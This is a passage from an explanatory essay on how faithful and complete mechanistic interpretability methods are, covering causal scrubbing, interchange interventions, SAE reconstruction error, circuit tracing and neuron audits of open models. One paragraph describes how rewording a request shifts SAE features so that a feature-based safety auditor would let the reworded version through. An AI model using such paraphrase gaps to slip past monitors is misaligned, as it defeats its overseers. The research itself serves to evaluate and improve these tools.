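5. Go further back and do the same to whatever feeds A and B. The second and third numbers should not matter to A, for instance, so those can come from any input too.
6. Run the rest of the network on these mixed activations, record how well it does on the reference input, and average over many repetitions.

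If the hypothesis is right, these swaps remove nothing the network needs. Redwood Research scores the result on a scale where 100% is the intact model's performance and 0% is a baseline, such as performance with shuffled labels. A vague hypothesis permits few swaps, so it scores well more easily than a detailed one, which permits many.

The first hypotheses that Redwood Research tested did moderately well or badly. One concerned a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. It claimed that two heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. A version that added details about the inputs to the first two heads recovered 88% of the model's performance. A version that added details about the third head instead recovered 84%, and a version with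 both sets of details recovered 72%. Even the 72% figure overstates the hypothesis's success, because the scrubbed model was often confidently wrong. Its loss (the penalty for bad predictions) was 1.22, about twice what a program would get by ignoring the string and always giving the same odds.

The other case was the repeat rule, in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. The standard account makes three claims about the second-layer head: its search depends only on the current token, the match depends only on information from the previous-token head, and the head copies only the token at the matching position. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports scores of 51%, 79% and 90% for these claims separately, and 35% for all three together, where 0% is the model's performance when its induction heads receive unrelated text. The standard account of how a model comes to predict "Quillane"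 therefore captured about a third of what those heads contributed.

The researchers then looked for what the account had left out. They found that the head compares up to three tokens, so it responds more strongly when a longer stretch of text repeats. It also relies on several first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. Adding these details raised the score to 91%, or 86% for a version with more specific claims. The new description is more faithful, but it is longer and harder to state, and it still covers only one mechanism in a tiny model.

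Redwood Research also got what Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both projects, later called "mediocre results" on the IOI circuit. In a comment on the original post, Shlegeris wrote that such findings had led the team to abandon interpretability within months. Shlegeris thinks nobody has ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and that nobody will. A reply pointed out that the published account of modular addition had held up quite well under causal scrubbing. The modular addition network is a toy model, so this result is compatible with Shlegeris's view.

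It is less clear how high a score should be, and one of the researchers admitted a few months later to being confused about how to interpret the numbers. A high score can also mislead. If two features always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. The effects of swaps that help on some inputs and hurt on others can cancel out in the average. An explanation that leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers, may look more successful than it should. The method can't test some claims at all, because it needs several inputs that agree exactly on the relevant property, and a large collection of web text may contain only one passage with a given name at three given positions.

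### What causal abstraction adds

Causal scrubbing makes changes that should not affect the model's output if the explanation is right. A researcher can also make a change that should alter the output, and check whether it changes as the explanation predicts. Causal abstraction takes this second approach. It is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a more detailed one. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, Geiger and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in 2021 and 2022, building on work by Beckers and Halpern.

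An explanation in this framework consists of an algorithm with named variables and a mapping $\tau$ from the network's activations to the values of those variables. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call the mapping consistent if computing first and translating afterwards gives the same result as translating first and computing afterwards:

$$\tau(\mathrm{Net}(h)) = \mathrm{Alg}(\tau(h)).$$

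Here $h$ stands for the activations at one stage, $\mathrm{Net}$ for what the network does to them, and $\mathrm{Alg}$ for the corresponding step of the algorithm.

The usual test is an interchange intervention. Suppose an algorithm for the IOI task has a variable for the position of the repeated name. In the sentence about Mary and John, the second name is repeated, so the answer is the first, "Mary". In "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a drink to", the first name is repeated. The intervention takes the activations that supposedly store this position in the Alice sentence and patches them into the network's run on the Mary sentence. With its variable changed from "second" to "first", the algorithm outputs "John", so the network should too. If the network still outputs "Mary", then those activations don't store the position, or the network doesn't use it as the algorithm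 does.

Repeating this over many pairs of a base sentence $b$ and a source sentence $s$ gives the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) for a variable $V$:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_{b,s}\big[\,\mathrm{Net}_{V \leftarrow s}(b) = \mathrm{Alg}_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\,\big].$$

The subscript means that $V$, or the activations mapped to it, takes its value from $s$ while everything else comes from $b$. An accuracy of 1 means that the network and the algorithm respond identically to every swap tested.

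An example in the dead-salmon paper of Méloux and colleagues shows how setting nodes to other values can reveal more than knocking them out. A system copies its input, 0 or 1, to two nodes A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Knocking out either node alone, by setting it to 0, doesn't change the output. A circuit with only A, a circuit with only B and a circuit with both therefore all match the system perfectly, and preferring smaller circuits doesn't decide between the first two. But if a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the system outputs 1, whereas the circuit with only B would output 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both nodes.

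Researchers must propose an algorithm before the method can test it. Stanford AI Lab acknowledges that researchers had to work out which hypotheses to test and might miss the real structure by testing the wrong ones. Distributed alignment search automatically finds good mappings between an algorithm and the model, even when variables are spread over many neurons. But Méloux and colleagues know of no systematic method for choosing the candidate algorithms.

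### Scores depend on how one intervenes

All of these tests replace an activation with something else, and the score depends on the replacement. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to an average, and resampling uses its value on another random input. Redwood Research argues for resampling because the claim under test is usually that a part carries no information relevant to the task, not that the model could do without it. Suppose that a head writes almost the same vector on every text and that later layers rely on it. The head carries no information about the input, so averaging or resampling its output changes very little, but setting it to 0 could severely damage the model's performance.

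Wang and colleagues used averages partly because they had found zero ablation noisy. They averaged over sentences with three different names, because an average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which is part of what the circuit has to detect. The 87% figure therefore depends on the task, the measure, the type of ablation and the reference sentences. Miller and co-authors found in 2024 that circuits' scores change with the type of ablation, so percentages for circuits tested in different ways aren't directly comparable.

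A small drop in performance after an ablation can mean that the part did nothing, or that something else made up for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a DeepMind paper, describes attention heads that become more important when others are ablated, much like the backup name movers. As a result, two natural measures of a part's importance, its direct effect on the output and the effect of removing it, agree much less than one would expect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports that this compensation is imperfect and noisy but occurs across the whole range of training text. Possibly 30% of it comes from the final rescaling of the residual stream, just before the unembedding, which changes when the part's output is missing.

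### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Because several methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, Méloux and colleagues propose using such networks as a control. The researcher applies the same method to $B$ copies of the network with randomised weights, and gives the explanation of the real network a score $T$ and the explanations of the copies scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The estimated probability of doing this well by chance is

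$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}.$$

Twenty copies are enough to reach the customary threshold of 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21.

Méloux and colleagues tested probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. They first used probes on BERT, an older language model from Google, to predict whether a film review is positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were they statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

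In a third experiment, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small model. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Adding random layers on top of them lowered this to 38%, but the later layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random ones. In this case, the model had computed something about geography beyond what its embeddings contained.

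A probe can succeed on a random network because information about the words survives a pass through random layers. The film reviews show that a successful probe is poor evidence that BERT computed the sentiment information, not that BERT lacks it. Causal methods can explain random networks too, even though interventions should be safer than probes because they reveal what a network uses and not only what is present in it. A claim about a circuit is therefore hard to assess without the same random-network control, which takes little compute compared with training a model.

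### The same meaning in other words

Tests usually sample inputs from the same source that suggested the hypothesis. Ladner and Althoff (September 2026) examined how rewording a sentence affects the features of sparse autoencoders and transcoders. In one example, the most active features on a request concern culture in the sense of cultivating a pathogen. When a synonym replaces one word, the most active features concern workplace culture instead. A safety auditor who relied on the features would block the original request and let the reworded one through.

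They used models from five families and reworded sentences in three ways: replacing one content word with a synonym, replacing all the content words before the final target, and having a language model rephrase the whole sentence. For each layer, they compared the 20 most active features before and after the rewording, dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. An overlap of 1 means the two sets are identical, and an overlap of 0.37 means about 11 of the 20 features remain. The table gives averages over the layers.

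| Model | Tool | One synonym | All synonyms | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
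| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The overlap was lowest for the GPT-2 SAE. In its worst layer, the overlap was 0.27 after one word was replaced with a synonym and 0.05 after a full rephrasing. Ladner and Althoff could try only some paraphrases, so others might reduce the overlap further.

These figures don't by themselves prove that the tools are unfaithful. If rewording a sentence changes what the model does, then a faithful description has to change as well. Ladner and Althoff make this point themselves, and also its converse: a tool that reported the same harmless features on every input would be perfectly stable and worthless. They therefore measured faithfulness separately. Around the activations of a sentence and its paraphrases they drew a continuous region $\mathcal{H}$, and they looked for the smallest $\delta$ for which they could prove that

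$$\lVert h - \mathrm{SAE}(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}.$$

The norm on the left is the largest error in any single coordinate. For a transcoder, the error is the difference between its output and the MLP's. A proof of this kind covers every point in the region, including untested ones.

Ladner and Althoff could certify an error below 1 for the SAE at layer 1 of GPT-2. That is not especially good, because adversarial rewording moves the model's own residual stream by similar amounts. The certified errors were larger at later layers, and they considered these arguably too large for meaningful interpretation. The largest errors they found by direct search also grew, so weakness in the proof method doesn't fully explain the increase. Transcoders generally had larger errors than SAEs, which makes sense because transcoders have to imitate a computation,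 while SAEs only have to rebuild their input.

When Ladner and Althoff retrained the layer-6 SAE to keep its error small over the whole region, the certified bound on that error fell by about 90%, and the SAE used 81% fewer active features. Yet they could guarantee that a feature would survive rewording for only two or three of the top 20. They attribute this largely to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the paraphrases with a single synonym. Standard SAEs and transcoders track the model poorly away from ordinary inputs, which better training can partly fix. A separate problem is that the model itself is sensitive to rewording, so no description can be both faithful to it and stable under rewording. The guarantees also apply to only one layer at a time, and Ladner and Althoff can't yet combine them into a guarantee for the whole model.

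### Whether only one description passes

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "no miracles" argument is a reason to think that a description that passes every test must be close to the truth, but it would be much less convincing if incompatible descriptions also passed. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the evidence determines it uniquely. Méloux and colleagues investigated whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense, using networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations.

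The main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms build XOR from simpler logical steps. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first", and accepts either. These algorithms produce the same outputs, so a mechanistic explanation should establish which one the network uses and where.

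Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in both directions that researchers use. Starting from circuits, they found 85 parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own. These had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each of their neurons as logical steps, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Starting from algorithms, they tested only the two just described and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Most of the explanations were incompatible with one another.

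As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

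How far this carries over to language models is uncertain. XOR has only four possible inputs, so it constrains an explanation very little, whereas a language model has to handle an enormous variety of text with the same parts, which may rule out more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations did fall, although it stopped falling significantly after four functions. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem goes away in large models needs to show why. Ladner and Althoff cite some evidence that it persists, at least for features, because SAEs trained on the same model and data learn different ones.

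Sutter and co-authors proved in 2025 that any algorithm can be fitted to any network if the mapping between activations and variables can be any function. This is possible because a complicated enough mapping can compute the algorithm itself, using the network's activations as little more than a record of the input. Méloux and colleagues cite this work as proof that existing methods of causal abstraction can, in general, explain random networks. Perfect accuracy is therefore evidence that a network runs the algorithm only if the mapping is simple. Researchers often require the mapping to be linear, but this makes the assumption that the model stores its variables linearly part of the hypothesis.

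Some researchers reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists don't need to choose between them. On this view, an explanation of a network is good enough if people can use it to predict and manipulate the network's behaviour. This was the central issue in a dispute about distributed alignment search. Makelov and co-authors objected that an intervention can activate a normally dormant pathway and so misrepresent how the model works. Wu and co-authors answered, among other things, that they could still use the resulting explanation to predict and control the model.

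The reply works for explanations that agree everywhere, as the two formulations of mechanics do. It works less well for explanations that agree only on the inputs and interventions tried so far, because they can give different predictions about new cases. In the two-node system, someone who believes that only B matters will predict every ordinary output correctly but be wrong as soon as something disturbs A. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report all the explanations that fit, instead of whichever one their method happened to return. Further interventions can only shorten the list, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the remaining explanations.

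## Measuring how much of the model a description leaves out

A circuit that passes every faithfulness test still describes how the model does only one task. Knowing which 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small find the indirect object doesn't help much to explain how the model continues a recipe or a list of dates. To measure how much of a model's general behaviour a description covers, researchers replace the part it describes with the description itself, run the altered model on ordinary text, and record how much worse its predictions get.

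### Loss recovered

The usual measure starts from the model's loss, which is the average over a text of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%. To score a sparse autoencoder, researchers measure the loss of the intact model, the loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activations, and the loss with those activations deleted, usually by setting them to zero. The share of loss recovered is

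$$\frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0, deletion raises it to 8.0, and the SAE gives 2.3. The SAE has then recovered $(8.0 - 2.3)/(8.0 - 2.0)$, or 95%.

The score depends heavily on how much deletion raises the loss, so it doesn't show that the SAE misses only a twentieth of what the model does. Setting the residual stream to zero halfway through a model wipes out everything it has computed so far, including which words are in the text. Almost any replacement would give a lower loss than that. The same SAE would have scored 90% if deletion had raised the loss to only 5.0, and 97% if deletion had raised it to 12.0.

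It is more informative to ask what sort of model has a loss of 2.3 when nobody has tampered with it. Loss falls slowly as developers spend more computing power on training. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to several hundred training runs. For a model that makes the best use of a compute budget $C$, it comes to roughly

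$$L(C) = 1.69 + k\,C^{-0.154},$$

where $k$ is a constant and 1.69 is the estimated loss of a perfect predictor, since nobody can predict text with certainty. In the example, the gap above this floor grows from 0.31 to 0.61. On this curve, a model with the larger gap would have had about 80 times less training compute. The constants vary with the text and the type of model, so 80 is only a rough figure, but a description that recovers 95% of the loss may well describe a much weaker model than the one it is supposed to explain.

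The same rise in loss matters less in a worse model. A rise from 4.5 to 4.8 would correspond to losing only about half the compute. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, raised this problem with how researchers reported SAE results, and added that an SAE could miss half or even 90% of a model's features while raising the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on SAEs, replied that measuring recovery from zero ablation "gives misleadingly big numbers". Neel Nanda agreed with the criticism but said it is hard to find the right scaling curve for a given model. He usually reports the plain increase in loss, which requires neither a scaling curve nor zero ablation.

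### The autoencoder on GPT-4

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025, first released in 2024), Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites the compute result as evidence of how much SAEs degrade a model's performance.

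The 10% figure is also for a single SAE at one layer. Following a computation from one layer to the next requires inserting several SAEs at once, which Bushnaq expected to make the result worse.

A larger SAE would do better, but perhaps not by enough. Gao and colleagues measured reconstruction error relative to the error of always guessing the average activation, and found that for the best SAE at a given cost it followed

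$$\text{error} = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

where $C$ is now the compute spent on the SAE as a fraction of the compute spent on training GPT-4. With a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's budget, the formula gives an error of about 24%. With a budget equal to GPT-4's own, it gives about 15%, and no budget brings it below 9%. Nobody should take the last two numbers literally, because they extrapolate far beyond the runs behind the formula. The error in the activations is also not the same as the damage to the model's predictions. Still, this is not the curve of a method that only needs a bit more money.

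*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* instead keeps the SAE fixed and slightly retrains the language model to work with it, which closed 30% to 55% of the gap in loss. This could be useful to a developer willing to deploy the retrained model, but it is less helpful for understanding the original, since the better fit comes from changing the model.

### What the errors look like

The part that an SAE misses is partly predictable, so researchers can't ignore it as they perhaps could random noise. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues call this unexplained part "dark matter". For each token, they tried to predict the error vector $h - \mathrm{SAE}(h)$ from the activations $h$ with a linear formula. They could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. Researchers can therefore tell in advance,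 from the activations alone, on which tokens the SAE will do badly.

Engels and colleagues think the predictable half of the error and the rest have different causes. The predictable half could consist largely of features that the SAE hasn't learned yet but a bigger one might. The remainder seems to contain fewer such features, since a second SAE trained on it did worse than one trained on the predictable part. They suggest that the SAE itself introduces some of this remaining error. The remainder still causes a proportional share of the damage to the model's predictions.

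Larger SAEs also mostly did poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones. An average score doesn't show this, because an SAE might recover 95% of the loss over a large collection of text and still do consistently poorly on a particular kind of passage that a safety auditor would want to know about.

### Circuit tracing and its remainder

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced whole computations using a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder made of readable features stands in for all of the original model's MLPs at once. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. With it, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts like those in training data.

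The replacement model is too inaccurate to explain individual answers, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. At every layer and token, add whatever the transcoder got wrong, as a fixed vector called an error node.
3. Fix each attention head's scores $A_{ij}$, and the rescaling of the stream, at the values they had in the original run.
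4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
5. Remove the nodes and connections that matter least, and interpret the graph that remains.

After the second and third steps, the corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The correction guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the features explain the output. An error node has outgoing connections but no incoming ones. It can push the model towards an answer, but the graph doesn't show what it represents or what caused it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also report how much of the influence on the output passes through features and how much comes from error nodes.

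Holding the attention scores fixed leaves a different gap, because the method then takes as given where each head attends. When "Professor" comes up a second time and the model predicts "Quillane", the graph would correctly show a connection from the earlier "Quillane" to the output. But it would leave out the more interesting part, which is why the second-layer head attended to that token rather than another. The graph would have the same gap for "Mary" and "John", where the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers addressed part of this problem in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by splitting an attention score into contributions from pairs of features.

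*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the original method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. In one well-known example, the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph has features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin, and when the researchers swapped in features for another state, the model named that state's capital. They report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even in those cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

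The 50% and the quarter measure different things and shouldn't be combined. The first is the accuracy of an automatic comparison on an 18-layer model, and the second is a judgement by the method's inventors about prompts they chose themselves. Both date from early 2025. Even so, neither figure supports calling the method complete.

### A second look at the cat and the car

All of these remainders arise because the researchers study an approximation. Someone who reads the model's own neurons has no reconstruction error. The field gave up on neurons because they seemed to mix unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped find the original examples of this mixing, argued that giving up on neurons had been a mistake.

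The most famous example is the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape they share. Cammarata also withdraws the circuit that introduced superposition in *Zoom In*, where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata had supposed that later neurons recovered the feature, but on a second look, no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit that spreads a feature across unrelated neurons and later recovers it.

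InceptionV1's last layer was the hardest to interpret, with almost no readable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. With the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions stood for broader concepts rather than mixtures of unrelated ones, so one neuron covered many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each. If networks combined unrelated features because they had too few neurons, the smallest versions should have had the most mixtures.

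This is good evidence about InceptionV1, and it removes an example that the field had relied on heavily. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to store many more arbitrary facts. It does not affect the toy network of Elhage, Hume and their co-authors, where superposition certainly occurs.

For language models, Cammarata proposes that most neurons with apparently mixed meanings result from "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect something related as well, and then something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the final neuron would think it mixed two unrelated things. Superposition would make such combinations arbitrary, since many others would have served the network equally well. If Cammarata is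 right, a researcher can trace how each combination arose by watching the neuron during training.

Knowing a neuron's history makes it easier to understand and remember, but doesn't shorten the list of things that activate it. A person predicting the model's behaviour still has to know that "do it yourself" is on the list and that other phrases about home repairs may not be. A clever enough reader, human or machine, can also find a link between almost any two topics, so there is a risk of seeing connections that aren't real. Tracking how the neuron develops during training guards against this much better than examining it only after training.

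### Auditing the neurons of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's headline figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The audit counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately, as two "poles", because in a gated MLP the two signs add opposite vectors to the residual stream and may have different jobs. About 90% of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

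Results were much worse in 2023. Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from each.

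Cammarata notes that the 90% also depends on several choices. One is how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people close to Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so counting weak activations gives these neurons more jobs, though related ones. Another choice is what counts as one thing, for example whether similar idioms in two languages do. The tools can also mistake related activations for unrelated ones. The audit tool looked only at the preceding text, so it marked some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated when the neuron was detecting that "boat" was about to come. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of the poles were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata didn't want to rely on a single score but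 included one because early readers felt lost without it.

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a compatible result by a different method, looking at what each neuron adds to the stream. This is how they had found that one neuron adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. It is encouraging that the knowledge is still readable, but because it is spread out, an explanation of a single fact may have to mention a large number of neurons.

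### How many neurons a prediction needs

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. On every forward pass, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

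As with the GPT-4 result, this small rise in loss corresponds to a large drop in compute. If the intact model had a loss of 2.0, an increase of 2.9% would take it to about 2.06, which on the curve of Hoffmann and colleagues corresponds to a model with roughly a third of the compute. The pruned model still does much better than GPT-4 with its SAE, but pruning is an easier test because the remaining neurons keep the exact activations the model computed, and nobody has to describe them. The result puts an upper limit on the number of activations that a description of one prediction would have to include. It doesn't provide the description, and the neurons that matter are different for the next token.

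Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions separately, using AI agents that experimented on each neuron and wrote a plain-language description of what it does. Given only the description, a judge model was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages in which the neuron fires. When the researchers deleted a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do without some grasp of what a neuron responds to.

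The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because random text is an easy comparison. The description "sports" would be enough to distinguish text that activates a basketball neuron from most text on the internet. The 73% is a better test because it measures an effect on the model, but it covers only strong activations, one neuron at a time. Tigges and colleagues find that the stronger an activation is, the more the model depends on it and the better a description fits. They also report that most neurons have one function, or one that matters far more than the others, but that some are polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes.

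The pruning result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, checked whether it holds for others by testing 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token, rather than fixing the share of neurons to remove. The table covers the dense models, which have a single MLP in each layer and no router.

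| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In every family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still went up. Larger models are therefore cleaner by share but not by number. The number is what matters to someone reading the description, who would have to go through 286,000 neurons for one token of text.

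Goodfire's choice of model probably helped as well. The pruning left untouched a shared expert that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. Mixture-of-experts models may also be easier to interpret in general. *The Expert Strikes Back* finds that using few experts at a time pushes both neurons and whole experts towards single meanings, with some experts specialising in jobs as narrow as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that ordinary clustering of the tokens made neurons look almost as selective as the router did, which suggests that much of the apparent selectivity comes from sorting the tokens first. However, inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model,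 and Cammarata's audit found dense and mixture-of-experts models to be roughly alike.

A narrow task needs far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. This is consistent with the hundreds of thousands in the table, because a hundred neurons can select between "is" and "are" while the rest of the model determines that a verb should come next, what the passage is about and what language it is in.

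All these results also depend on which texts are used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that an interpretation is valuable only if it helps in unfamiliar situations, and that it should at least be more informative than reading the prompt. The post proposes tests on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn within the prompt, on attempts to get round its safety training, and on the rare "glitch" tokens that make some models behave strangely. Such inputs are so rare in ordinary text that they barely affect the average loss. Paraphrases cause the same difficulty for SAE features.

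### The parts that are not neurons

The IOI circuit and the repeat rule both depend on attention heads, which contain no neurons, so a perfect account of every neuron would leave out how information moves from one token to another. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, seems to accept this. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Thinking in Silico*, he says he expects that no single tool will be enough. He considers MLPs already fairly sparse and tractable, but thinks the residual stream needs a method that finds groups of related directions and attention needs one that takes apart the weights.

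Even within the MLPs, readable neurons may leave out some of the model's features. In 2022, Anthropic tried to make more neurons readable with an activation function called SoLU, which lets the strongest neurons in a layer suppress the weaker ones. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that more neurons did become readable, but the researchers suspected that SoLU had created two tiers of features. Some lined up with neurons, while others were spread thinly over many neurons and had little effect unless the first kind was absent, and a later rescaling step restored their strength. The researchers thought these hidden features were essential to the model's performance and harder to study than before, and someone who looked only at the neurons could easily have missed them.

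Today's models don't use SoLU, so this is a precedent and not an objection to Goodfire's findings. The pruning experiment partly addresses it, since deleting the weak activations would destroy features spread thinly over them, and the loss rose only a little. The remaining 2.9% could still contain things that matter. Loss is averaged over every token, including the easy ones, so a model could lose an uncommon ability with little effect on the average.

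### Ninety per cent and a hundredth of a per cent

One researcher called Cammarata's essay the most important AI paper of the year. MIT Technology Review collected less enthusiastic reactions in an article titled *We were looking at it wrong*, which *Media Monitor* summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of explaining neural networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

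Potts's first complaint is weaker than it was in October, because Goodfire has since published experiments. The second complaint and Hilton's number are harder to answer. Hilton's percentage and Cammarata's differ by a factor of nine thousand, but they measure different things. Cammarata's is the share of neuron poles whose main function someone can describe, while Hilton's is a share of the model's inner workings, which include how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

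Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or about 1.6 million neurons. Each neuron needs a label for each of its two poles, which makes about 3.3 million labels. But any neuron can influence any neuron in a later layer through the residual stream, so there are some 1.3 trillion possible connections, not counting attention. Most of these are probably negligible on any given text, but the labels don't show which ones matter, or when. A researcher could have correct labels for a Dallas neuron, a Texas neuron and an Austin neuron and still not know whether the model gets from Dallas to Austin through Texas or has memorised that the two cities go together. Similarly, engineers who understand the MOS 6502 processor know what every transistor does, but they would still need to see the program to explain why a character in Donkey Kong jumps at a particular moment.

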